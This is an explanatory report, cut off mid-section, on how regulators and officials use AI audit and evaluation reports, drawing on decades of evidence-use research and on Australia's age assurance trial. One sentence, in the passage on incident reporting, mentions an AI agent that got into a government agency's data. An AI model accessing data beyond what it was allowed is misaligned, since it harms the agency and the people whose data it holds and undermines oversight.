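# How regulators use technical AI audit and evaluation reports

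## What are AI audit and evaluation reports, and what does it mean to use one?

AI audit and evaluation reports describe how AI systems behave, or how well the organisations behind them control the risks. Companies, consultancies, universities, campaign groups and state laboratories write them. Many of the intended readers are ministers, legislators and their staff, or work for regulators, the public bodies with legal power to supervise, investigate or penalise. Scholars have studied what officials do with technical findings since the 1970s, mostly in education, health and social policy, and most of the terms for discussing the use of AI reports come from that research.

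In 2025, the Australian Government received one such report, on whether online services could check users' ages without compromising privacy and security. Testers examined more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings*. Some of these technologies use AI to estimate a person's age from their face or hand movements. The main volume, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), gives as its headline finding that there is no substantial technological obstacle to checking ages. The best age-estimation systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average.

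The testers deliberately left open whether to deploy the technology and how much error to accept, because they saw these as policy questions. A minister could therefore write age checks into the rules, decide that the errors were too large and drop the idea, ask a regulator for guidance on which methods suit which services, or quote the report and change nothing. Comms Room reported in *Government trial confirms age assurance tech can protect young Australians online* that the communications minister, Anika Wells, called it "the latest piece of evidence" that platforms have the technology to protect young people.

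The trial also involved a narrower decision about how to treat people close to the age limit, where age estimates are least certain. *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation*, in Biometric Update, quotes the testers on a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of the limit. If the limit is 16, a platform can add a buffer and admit only people whom the software estimates to be 18 or older. That keeps out most 14-year-olds who look older than they are, but it also turns away many real 16- and 17-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age. The testers treat this trade-off as unavoidable, and a minister could not use further testing to determine how many 17-year-olds it is acceptable to wrongly refuse to avoid wrongly admitting one 14-year-old.

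### Evaluations, audits and the kinds of report

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system does or can do. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a red-teaming exercise (testers try to make the system misbehave) or an accuracy trial. An audit is a formal assessment of an AI system or its operator against stated criteria, and it usually rests on one or more evaluations. The Australian trial was an evaluation, as its testers stressed. They did not check any product for compliance with the law, published no ranking, and told vendors who wanted an individual record to seek independent audit and certification.

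Other writers define these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. It treats an audit as a systematic examination that does either or both to give outsiders assurance. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, counts audits as one of several types of evaluation, alongside risk assessments and certifications before release.

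The criteria matter more to an official than the label. An auditor can report a pass or a fail only if someone has defined what counts as a pass, and in AI that definition is often unsettled. Commenters to NTIA disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before the field had agreed on criteria. Some also warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. NTIA said that, at a minimum, an audit should be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, and about the controls around it.

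Five kinds of report reach officials most often. A *bias audit* compares how a system treats different groups, for instance whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than similarly qualified men. An *accuracy test of a deployed tool* measures how often a system already in service gets the answer right. The Australian trial did some of both. Its headline findings include that the systems performed broadly consistently across demographic groups, but a reader who stops there would miss the age estimation chapter's finding that some of them were less accurate for older adults, for non-Caucasian users and for female-presenting people near the age limits.

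A *system card* is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes the model's behaviour and risks. Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also note that system cards often cite outside findings, which readers can check the company's account against.

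*Third-party and government evaluations of frontier models* cover the most capable general-purpose systems, which Brundage and colleagues define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. The testers include private organisations and government institutes that test AI models but do not regulate them, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tests by these two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, so a finding can lead to changes within a company without any regulator acting on it. Access is a weak point because AISI sees models early under voluntary agreements with the developers, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in October 2026, and such agreements can lapse.

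The last kind is a *regulator's own compliance audit*, in which officials inspect a company's records, staff and systems to decide whether it is obeying the law. The same body writes the report and has the power to act on it, which removes several of the obstacles that other reports face.

### Reading an error rate

Many of these reports use two technical terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a city's police point a camera at a station entrance and compare every face with a watchlist of wanted people. The software gives each comparison a similarity score. The *match threshold* is the score above which the software returns a candidate for an officer to look at. In one week, ten people on the watchlist and 10,000 others walk past.

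With the threshold at 0.60, the software flags nine of the ten wanted people and 100 of the 10,000 others. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the thing sought that a test or system flags anyway. Here it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. If the police raise the threshold to 0.70, the software might flag only 10 innocent people, a rate of 0.1%, but it might also find only seven of the ten wanted people. The higher threshold would reduce false positives but miss more wanted people, with no improvement in the software itself.

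At the lower threshold, the police stop 109 people, and 100 of them are innocent. The false positive rate is only 1%, because it is the share of innocent passers-by who were stopped by mistake. An officer at the station cares about mistakes as a share of the people flagged, which is 92%. The two figures differ so much because innocent passers-by outnumber wanted people a thousand to one. Both are correct, so someone writing a press release could use either.

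Averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 innocent people belong to an ethnic minority, and 60 of the 100 false matches fall on them. Their false positive rate is 3%, six times the 0.5% rate for the other 8,000 people, while the overall rate is still 1%. An accuracy test that gives only the overall rate would miss this gap, which a bias audit is meant to find. British police had to choose between thresholds after tests found bias in their facial recognition software.

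### Who reads the reports, and how they arrive

People with quite different powers may read the same report. The right-hand column lists questions that each reader might ask about the Australian trial.

| Reader | What they can decide | A question for the age-check report |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and their staff | Pass, amend or reject laws; call witnesses; vote budgets | Should the law oblige platforms to check ages at all? |
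| Ministers | Propose laws, make detailed rules under existing ones, fund programmes, order more tests | Which methods should the rules allow? |
| Supervisors (regulator staff who oversee companies from day to day) | Issue guidance, demand information, press a company to change a setting | Is this platform's buffer wide enough? |
| Enforcement lawyers | Open a case, seek a fine or an order, settle, or drop the matter | Would this error rate help to prove a breach? |
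| In-house technical units | Check or repeat the tests and advise colleagues; they seldom decide alone | Did the testers include dim lighting and cheap cameras? |

Few of these people can act alone. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review by the National Research Council, an American advisory body, concluded that in almost all cases no single decision maker has the power to turn research into policy. Coalitions, conflicting values and other people's expectations also affect the outcome. According to the *Progress update* of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, the department in charge, the online safety regulator and the privacy regulator all commented on the trial before the testers submitted the final ten-volume report.

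Reports also originate in different ways. A government may commission one, as Australia did for its age assurance trial. The report then addresses a decision that somebody has to make, and a reader is waiting for the answer. But critics may suspect that the government wanted a particular result. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, recounts that the group's chair, John Pane, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the trial's preliminary report and press release.

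Other reports arrive because the law requires companies to file them. Australia may add such requirements. *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (UA.News) reports that in November 2026 the government accepted a review's recommendations to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a duty on AI companies to allow independent assessments of their models. The review followed an incident in June in which an AI agent built by OpenAI got into data held by a government agency. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in mid-September. A filing duty gives officials information they would otherwise get late or never, but it doesn't provide anyone to read it. In the 1960s, new federal social programmes in the United States often came with compulsory evaluations. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) describes school evaluations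 that met the legal requirement and then went unused.

Finally, researchers publish reports that no official asked for. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to chatbots, apparently on its own initiative. Computer Weekly (2026) reported in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* that many answers were right, but that quality varied considerably and the chatbots rarely admitted to not knowing. One wrongly told users that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. The findings were timely, because the UK government had announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to build AI assistants for public services shortly before, but no official was obliged to respond.

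### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Using a report involves more than reading it, and people mean several things by "use". *Instrumental use* happens when an official applies a finding directly to a specific decision. *Conceptual use* happens when a finding changes how officials understand a problem but does not by itself determine a decision. *Symbolic use* happens when officials cite or commission a report to justify a position they already hold, or to delay action.

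These terms come from American research of the 1970s on how government uses social science. Alkin and King credit Robert Rich with the split between instrumental and conceptual use, which Rich drew in 1977 from a study of federal decision-making. They credit Karin Knorr, writing in the same year, with symbolic use. The sociologist Carol Weiss did most to explain the conceptual kind, and Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, laid out a finer scheme of seven models:

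1. *Knowledge-driven:* a discovery opens up a new possibility, and action follows from it.
2. *Problem-solving:* officials face a decision and ask researchers for the missing facts.
3. *Interactive:* researchers and officials exchange views over time, and research is one voice among many.
4. *Political:* people who have already taken sides use research as ammunition.
5. *Tactical:* officials under pressure point to the fact that research is under way, whatever it may find.
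6. *Enlightenment:* ideas from research seep into the way officials see a problem.
7. *Intellectual enterprise:* research and policy both respond to the concerns of their time, and each influences the other.

Roughly, the first two models are instrumental, the enlightenment model is conceptual, and the political and tactical models are symbolic. The interactive model can lead to any of these kinds of use. The seventh mainly describes how the same public debate influences both testers and ministers, rather than a way of using a report. Later scholars have added *imposed use*, in which a rule obliges officials to apply evidence. This category fits AI reports better than most social science because some laws now require audits.

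The invented station camera example shows how one document can be put to all three main uses. Suppose a university laboratory writes up the figures and sends them to the government. Staff at the data protection regulator see that false matches fall on the minority six times as often as on everyone else, and they order the police to raise the threshold to 0.70, which is instrumental use. A legislator's adviser, who has no decision to make about cameras, learns from the report that one overall rate can hide a large gap. Two years later the adviser drafts a bill requiring error rates by group for software that detects benefit fraud, without remembering where the idea came from. This is conceptual use. The interior minister, who had promised cameras in every station before the laboratory began its work, tells parliament that the system finds nine out of ten wanted people. This is symbolic use.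 If the minister answered critics by ordering a second study and left the cameras running, that would also be symbolic use, of the delaying kind that Knorr described.

Symbolic use seems to have some benefits. In the National Research Council's view, once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. Hanney, Gonzalez-Block and colleagues (2003), in *The utilisation of health research in policy-making*, allow that delay can also be useful, since commissioning a study can give a government time to avoid a rash decision. Both points seem right, but the cameras can still wrongly flag people while the second study is in progress.

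The boundaries between the categories are also blurry. Alkin and King quote an example from a 1978 article by Donald Pelz. If evidence persuades an official to choose one option over another, the use is instrumental. If the official has already chosen and the evidence strengthens a private conviction, it is conceptual. If the official then shows the same evidence to a committee to win the argument, it is symbolic. By this standard, Wells's remark about the age trial looks symbolic, because the minister was presenting the findings to the public in support of reforms already in progress. But we can't tell from it what civil servants did with the chapter on buffers.

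### The ladder of use

Another way to describe use is by how far a report gets. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder*, adapted an earlier scale by Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky into six rungs, each of which builds on the one before. For an AI report they would run as follows:

- **Transmission:** the report reaches an official.
- **Cognition:** the official reads and understands it.
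- **Reference:** the official cites it in a briefing, a speech or a consultation paper.
- **Effort:** the official tries to get the finding adopted, successfully or not.
- **Influence:** the finding affects a decision.
- **Application:** the authority carries the decision out, for instance by changing the threshold on the cameras.

The ladder captures uses of a report that don't change a rule. An official who argued from a report for a higher threshold and lost has still used it, but a count of changed rules would miss this. The ladder also helps show where the process failed. A report that nobody opened needs a different remedy from one that a technical unit understood but a minister overruled.

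The scale's weakness is that it assumes readers climb the rungs in order. The interior minister in the example can reach the third rung without the second, because quoting a figure does not require understanding it. The adviser skips the third rung and changes a bill without ever citing the laboratory. Scholars also disagree about what the third rung, "reference", means. In some versions of the scale it is a citation, and in others it is a change in the reader's frame of reference, which is close to conceptual use and leaves no written record.

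### Why use is hard to observe

Instrumental use is the easiest to find, partly because of how researchers defined it. Rich counted a case as instrumental when officials could document specifically how they had used the knowledge, and as conceptual when they could not tie it to a documented action. Searches of documents will therefore undercount other kinds of use. Carrie Conaway, a former head of research at the Massachusetts education department, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common and harder to measure, though surveys of officials give only a rough idea of the proportions.

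Asking officials only partly solves the problem. The William T. Grant Foundation, an American funder of research on young people, points out that evidence mixes with everything else that reaches a busy office, so people struggle to say afterwards what influenced them. Some use evidence without knowing it, as when a school district adopts a curriculum based on good research that nobody in the district has read. Similarly, a ministry might buy an AI tool with a cautious default threshold without knowing that the vendor chose it after a critical audit. The National Research Council doubts that users can make sharp distinctions when they explain how they use knowledge.

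An audit can also have an effect before there is a report to cite. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may invest earlier in safeguards. If so, the auditors may find little wrong, and their report will appear to have changed nothing.

Citations can overstate a report's influence. A footnote in a white paper shows that someone had the report, but not that the policy would have been different without it. Hanney and colleagues ask whether the policy would have changed anyway, and they recommend tracing the policy process in detail to find out. For an AI report, that means looking at what officials had drafted or promised before it arrived. If a minister reverses a public commitment and gives the test results as the reason, that is about the best evidence one can expect, although a lawsuit or hostile press coverage may also have contributed to the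 reversal.

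## What makes officials treat evidence as worth using?

Documents seldom record what changed an official's mind, so researchers studying why governments use some findings and ignore others have mostly asked the people involved. Since the 1970s they have questioned civil servants, advisers and scientists, mostly in health and social policy. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, but predictions of how officials will treat an AI audit have to start from it.

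### Two communities

In 1979 the American social scientist Nathan Caplan proposed that researchers and officials talk past each other because they belong to two communities. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* traces the idea to the writer C. P. Snow, who described science and the humanities as "two cultures" in 1959. According to the National Research Council's summary, each community has its own language, values, rewards and professional circle. Researchers want an accurate account of the world, including its complications, and tend to speak in probabilities, while officials need a workable answer to a particular problem and look for definite statements. Researchers can also usually wait for more data, but officials often can't.

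Suppose a university laboratory tests a hiring tool on one employer's data and finds that it rejects women two to six percentage points more often than similarly qualified men. The researchers will want to explain the range and warn that other employers might see different results. A minister's adviser who wants to know by Friday whether the tool discriminates may well read ten pages of caveats and conclude that the laboratory found little.

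Caplan's picture helps to explain misunderstandings of this sort, and it encouraged the use of knowledge brokers, who carry findings between researchers and officials. The National Research Council finds it less useful for explaining who uses what evidence. Writers in this tradition list many faults on both sides. They say that researchers pick questions no official has asked, deliver late and write for each other, while officials fail to state their aims in terms that anyone could research and have little incentive to read the results. But the list doesn't show which faults matter most, how they interact, or whether they occur outside the settings where they were noticed.

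AI reports also involve more than the two communities of researchers and officials. The staff of the UK AI Security Institute do technical research inside government, so they belong partly to both. The engineers who write a system card share the researchers' language, but their employer has a commercial interest in how officials read the card. Officials can therefore understand a developer's report and still have good reason not to trust it, and better communication won't solve that problem.

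### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A more influential account starts from the information and asks what it needs before people on both sides will rely on it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They concluded that information has to be credible, relevant and legitimate. (Their own word for relevance is "salience".)

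Information is credible if the reader believes it meets scientific standards and comes from a trustworthy source. It is relevant if it bears on a choice the reader faces, at the right scale and time. It is legitimate if the reader thinks the process behind it was fair and considered the interests and concerns of the people it affects. Cash and colleagues treat timing as part of relevance, but it helps to separate the two, because a report can answer the right question but arrive after the vote.

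Different audiences can make these judgements differently about the same document. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with a state's geological survey of an aquifer, a body of underground water. State officials trust it because the state's best geologists did the work and other scientists reviewed it. Local landowners may distrust it because the geologists don't know conditions on their farms. A police force could similarly distrust a laboratory's test of facial recognition software because the laboratory had never worked with the force's cameras.

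Most officials cannot check technical work themselves, so they judge its credibility indirectly. According to Cash and colleagues, they look at whether the process seemed to follow science or somebody's interests, which experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Past accuracy is harder to judge in AI, a new field where few testers have a long record. Opponents of a finding can also exploit any disagreement among experts, and a company facing a fine has a strong incentive to look for it.

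The strongest claim in the 2002 paper is that an effort to inform policy works only if it is credible, relevant and legitimate enough for several audiences at once, and that a surplus of one quality does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review from the 1990s, addressed questions that held little interest for the governments that were its main audience, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned its fairness because so few of their own scientists took part. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 journal article by the same team, claims only that efforts that improve all three qualities together are more likely to be effective.

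Later papers still use the scheme. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines climate information as usable when it is sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* applies the scheme to regional hubs that supply public agencies with satellite data. The hubs were based in respected local institutions, worked with leading scientists and let users help design the services. As a result, agencies trusted them enough to share data they had previously guarded.

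The evidence for thresholds is weaker than this popularity suggests. Cash and colleagues drew on four sets of cases, a literature review and workshops with practitioners. They say that thresholds exist and shift between issues and over time, but they do not locate any, which makes the claim hard to test. Unless somebody measured the three qualities beforehand, one can always explain an ignored report by saying that some quality fell short. The theory works better as a checklist for testers than as a prediction of what officials will do.

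The three qualities do not cover whether people are able to use the evidence. Farmers in southern Africa did not get the forecasts in time and did not know how to interpret them, and some might have lacked the means to act on them anyway. A small regulator without a technical unit could likewise be unable to use an AI evaluation, even if it accepts the evaluation as sound, relevant and fair.

### When raising one quality lowers another

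Steps that raise one of the three qualities often lower another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but critics may say that politics has biased the science. Scientists who shut officials out to protect their credibility may answer questions that no one in government needs answered.

Excluding users from research can make its results less useful, as crop breeding shows. Scientific breeders traditionally kept farmers out of their trials because they feared losing the ability to standardise their experiments. The research kept its scientific standing, but the new varieties lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted and did not suit local conditions. The maize and wheat centre has since tried several ways of involving farmers, from letting them choose among finished varieties to breeding jointly throughout. A standard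 benchmark for AI systems involves a similar trade-off. Testing every system on the same tasks makes the comparison clean, but an official who must approve one tool for one hospital may learn little from it.

Involving more groups in a study can make it more legitimate but less credible. Suppose the laboratory in the hiring example invites the vendor, a trade union and a women's rights group to comment on its draft. Each can correct mistakes, and will find it harder to complain later that nobody listened. But if the laboratory then drops a finding after the vendor objects, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it fixed an error or gave in to pressure. Participants may also pull the study towards their own concerns until it no longer answers the regulator's question, and they may still reject the result. The chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia resigned from the advisory board of Australia's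 age assurance trial over the trial's preliminary report.

Time creates another trade-off, which Cash and colleagues do not include in their list. Longer checking makes a finding more credible and also later. The invented station cameras can show how much credibility a delay buys. In one week, 60 of 2,000 minority passers-by and 40 of 8,000 others set off false matches, which makes the minority's rate six times as high. Now suppose the laboratory had recorded only one day, with 300 minority passers-by and 1,200 others, and counted nine false matches in the minority group and six among everyone else. The rates are the same, 3% and 0.5%, and so is the ratio. But 15 errors are so few that, by the usual 95% standard, the true ratio could lie anywhere between about 2 and 17. A full week narrows the range to between 4 and 9, and four weeks to between 5 and 7. (These ranges treat every passer-by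 as a separate case, although commuters walk past every day, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

If a parliamentary committee votes on the cameras in ten days, a four-week study will come too late. Members who would object to any clear gap between groups can act on one day of data, because even the low end of the range is a doubling, while members who would tolerate a doubling but not a quadrupling need the full week. The extra precision from four weeks of data would not affect the vote. With AI, the vendor may also have replaced the software by the time the longer study appears.

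Legitimacy and credibility can also reinforce each other. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, the official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet and had no way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen saw. The inshore fishermen called the process unfair. They also seem to have been more accurate about the state of the stocks, so including them would probably have improved the science as well as its reception. Canada's fisheries department later opened up its assessments, and Cash and colleagues report that preliminary interviews suggested gains in both legitimacy and credibility. People affected by an AI system may likewise know about failures that testers haven't thought to look for.

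South-west Nebraska managed the tensions by involving users in only some stages. Farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as the effect of capping pumping or switching from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model and had other scientists review it, and local technicians supplied measurements from the wells. The manager of the local water district and a county farm adviser acted as go-betweens, and each answered both to local people and to a state agency or university. Several Texas water districts had no such arrangement, and by the late 1990s their managers were ready to restrict pumping but lacked findings that would convince their constituents. A regulator is in much the same position when it suspects a problem with an AI system but has no report that would stand up to the company's reply.

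### What officials and researchers report

Case studies like these cannot show how common each difficulty is. The usual source for that is *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014), which counts how many studies reported each factor as a barrier to using evidence and how many reported it as a help. It covers 145 studies from July 2000 to September 2012, mostly on health, with some on criminal justice, drugs, traffic and the environment.

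| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as a help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Format of the findings | 18 | 26 |
| Political will | 13 | 21 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 8 | 39 |
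| Relationship with researchers or information staff | 8 | 37 |
| Legal or legislative support | 5 | 3 |

Access ranks first in both columns, partly because the category covers whether the research exists as well as whether an official can get it. The problem is probably different for AI reports. Many are free to download, but developers hold much of the most useful test data and decide how much to publish.

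Personal contact appears to be one of the biggest helps. The review lists collaboration, relationships and contact separately, but the group they belong to is reported as a help in 98 of the 145 studies. A lack of collaboration is reported as a barrier in only eight. One possible reason is that people are more likely to notice a good working relationship than the lack of one. Another is that many of the studies collected researchers' own views, and researchers may overestimate how much contact with them matters. The review does not show which explanation is right.

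Legal duties, in the last row, barely appear in this literature, but they matter more for AI. Some of the AI audits that officials receive exist only because a law requires them. Most of what we know about officials who could choose whether to look at research therefore provides little evidence about how they treat reports they have to look at.

Innvar also led an earlier review, in 2002, of 24 studies, all on health. It found much the same. Personal contact, timeliness and relevance helped, while mistrust between scientists and officials and struggles over power and budgets got in the way. One would expect a health ministry in a poor country and a criminal justice department in a rich one to face different obstacles, so Oliver and colleagues suspect that the answers look alike because researchers keep using the same methods.

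Those methods are mostly interviews and surveys. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported people's perceptions and 64 their experiences, while only 14 offered documentary proof of how officials used evidence and 11 offered observations. Studies that questioned both researchers and officials often included more researchers. Oliver and colleagues add that officials may fear their performance is being monitored, which gives them a reason to blame poor access to evidence more readily than their own lack of interest. The review also counts how many studies mention each factor, not how much the factor matters, so one mentioned in 60 studies may still matter less than one mentioned in 10.

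Surveys can reach more people, although they too depend on what officials say about themselves. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, questioned 833 government officials. They found that applying research directly to decisions, gaining understanding from it and using it as justification all play a significant role in government agencies at the same time. How much officials used research varied greatly between policy areas. A few factors explained increases in each kind of use, but their effects differed between kinds. So a step that makes officials more likely to apply an AI audit to a decision may not make them more likely to learn from it.

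The William T. Grant Foundation reports another estimate, from a study of how US federal legislators and their staff used research on childhood obesity between 2000 and 2014. Of 6,684 recorded uses, 68% were conceptual, meaning that the research changed how people thought about the problem. This supports the long-held suspicion that conceptual use is the most common kind, at least among legislators. Amara and colleagues found large differences between policy areas, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage for AI, and even less for regulators, who work mostly on particular cases.

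More recent reviews differ from earlier ones more in their questions than in their findings. Verboom and Baumann (2020), in *Mapping the Qualitative Evidence Base on the Use of Research Evidence*, found 319 qualitative studies of health policy, covering 72 countries, with three-quarters published after 2009. Just under a third looked at what helps or hinders the use of evidence, but only 23 made this their main purpose. The largest group, 68 studies, followed the role of evidence in a particular decision, which is a better way to learn why a report mattered because the researcher can see what else was going on. But 88% of all the studies used interviews and only 10% used observation, and half used no theory. Just nine examined an attempt to improve the use of evidence.

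### The political objection

Many political scientists think that work on barriers to using evidence rests on a mistaken picture of how governments decide. In that picture, officials identify a problem, set goals, list the options, predict the consequences and choose the best match. Research supplies the missing facts, so removing the barriers should lead to better decisions. The National Research Council, reviewing decades of criticism, reports a consensus against this as a general account of policymaking. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon pointed out that people settle for a good enough option, and Charles Lindblom pointed out that governments mostly move in small steps from existing policy. Carol Weiss thought that research shaped a decision directly only through "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances".

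John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers the best-known alternative. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport, and described three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have been developing for years, and political events such as elections and swings in the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, often because a crisis or a new government opens what Kingdon calls a policy window. Advocates with a proposal ready then have a short time to attach it to a current problem. Verboom and Baumann found this theory more often than any other, in 19 of the studies they reviewed.

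If Kingdon is right, whether officials use a report depends heavily on things its writers do not control. A careful study of bias in benefit fraud software may go unread for three years, then reach the front pages when the software wrongly accuses a well-known person, even though the study is no more credible than before. A better study that comes out a month after parliament has dealt with the scandal may have no effect.

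The objection also concerns values. The British political scientist Paul Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of information about a problem, from ambiguity, which is disagreement about what the problem is. Evidence can reduce uncertainty, but only argument and political choice can resolve ambiguity. Two ministers may accept every figure in the laboratory's report on the station cameras and still disagree because one sees a crime problem, in which catching nine out of ten wanted people is a success, and the other sees a problem of privacy and equal treatment. A more precise study would not bring them closer to agreement. Cairney and Kathryn Oliver, who led the 2014 review, have warned researchers not to expect policymaking to work like evidence-based medicine.

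This is not necessarily a fault. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* treats both evidence and ideology as valid parts of policymaking, and suggests that "evidence-informed" may be a better phrase than "evidence-based". Voters elect politicians partly for their values, so a minister who left every choice to testers would be giving up part of the job.

The most sceptical view is that officials use evidence mainly as a weapon. The political scientist Jeffrey Henig, quoted by the National Research Council, says that his discipline leans towards treating data as "sources of power first and foremost". Boswell argues on a University of Edinburgh blog that research can be valuable to politicians for symbolic reasons, which an account of research as a means to better decisions overlooks. Innvar's 2002 review gives this some support, as it lists findings that confirmed current policy among the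 things that helped officials to use research.

### How much of the objection applies to regulators

The objection is strongest against the hope that a good report will by itself produce a new law. It is weaker where someone else has already made the political choice. The National Research Council acknowledges that some decisions follow almost mechanically from data, such as how many seats each US state gets in the House of Representatives after a census. Legislators argued over values when they wrote the formula, and they don't need to repeat the argument after each census. Similarly, if a law forbids police to use facial recognition whose false positive rate for one ethnic group is more than twice the rate for another, a regulator with the laboratory's figures has a fairly narrow question to answer.

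But such rules are uncommon. The council cites an estimate that programmes with a formal evidence base took up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Many laws use words like "appropriate" or "reasonable", which leave some value judgements to the regulator. Regulators also have to choose which companies to investigate on a limited budget, and ministers may have views about which ones they should choose. So politics affects regulators' use of evidence too, though probably less than it affects a legislature's.

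Evidence has a place in Kingdon's theory. Routine figures, such as a rising number of accidents, help draw attention to a problem, and specialists discard proposals that look unworkable long before a policy window opens. A report with no influence this year may supply the figures people quote when a scandal comes. But ideas tend to lose their qualifications as they spread, and Weiss warned that the result could be "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment. An official may remember for years that facial recognition is biased, or that it finds nine out of ten people, and forget which software, threshold and watchlist the claim was about.

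The disagreement is then about how many decisions depend on disputed facts and how many on disputed aims. One test for any single report is whether the officials concerned would choose differently if its main figure were half as large. If they would, more credible testing could change the outcome; otherwise, the testers have little to gain from another round of tests.

### What carries over to AI regulators

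Neither large review covers the regulation of AI. Verboom and Baumann also counted only research by academics or in academic journals, which would exclude most system cards and many consultants' bias audits. Nelson et al. (2023) reviewed twenty years of work on the subject, and the questions they leave for future research include how the use of evidence differs between policy, social and physical science, and what effects that use has. The first question matters here because an AI evaluation is more like an engineering test than like most of the research in these studies.

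A health researcher usually wants the ministry to act on the findings, but the author of an AI report may be the company under supervision, which might prefer that the regulator not act. In that case, personal contact, which the reviews present as helpful, also has a drawback. A supervisor who meets a developer's safety team every month will understand its tests better, but may also become less willing to doubt them.

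Some of the reasoning should still apply to AI regulators because, like other officials, they have little time and work to deadlines set by others, and most of them must rely on others to judge technical quality. In 167 of the studies that Verboom and Baumann reviewed, the only policymakers were unelected officials, such as civil servants and advisers, who are closer to regulators in position than ministers are. Officials will probably often ignore an AI report that is late, hard to understand or irrelevant, but the literature gives no basis for saying how often. It also does not show whether a testing institute should spend its next month on a second round of tests or on visits to the regulator, because the reviews count how many studies mention each factor and do not measure how much difference it makes.

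## Do officials change their decisions when shown good evidence?

Experiments can measure how much a piece of evidence influences officials. Some researchers give a finding to randomly chosen officials, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do. Others ask officials to judge invented programmes, varying the descriptions at random to see which details affect the answers. The main experiments covered topics such as tax letters, preschool programmes, evictions and public services, and none used findings about an AI system.

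### Telling mayors about tax reminders

The clearest case of evidence changing a policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with a national association of municipalities at its training convention for mayors in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor described several trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes, told the mayors that the average effect was about 12%, and handed out a short written summary. The other 937 attended the convention as usual.

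Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned all the towns without knowing which group each was in, and reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of the comparison towns were using reminders. Attending the session raised the share of towns using reminders by about 10 percentage points.

That figure is uncertain. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener on new ideas than the rest, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. The gap was only about four points, which they scaled up to allow for the absentees. The margin of error is also wide, and the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points. However, tax officials, who had little reason to flatter the researchers, gave much the same answers as the mayors. Tax officials in the invited towns also estimated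 the letters' effects more accurately, although only the mayors had attended the session, so the information seems to have spread within the town hall.

Reminder letters are an easy case because they cost little, bring in money, offend few people, and can be ordered by a mayor alone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that evidence might not have the same effect on decisions about costlier or more controversial policies. They also cannot rule out that some mayors merely learned that such letters existed, or that a recommendation without research behind it would have worked as well. A trusted association and well-known universities ran the session, and the same facts from a less familiar source might have had less effect.

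### Why cities drop ideas that worked

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the messages governments send to the public. The cities adopted the tested version after about 20 of the trials (27%), although one would expect evidence to influence a government most when it has tested the idea itself.

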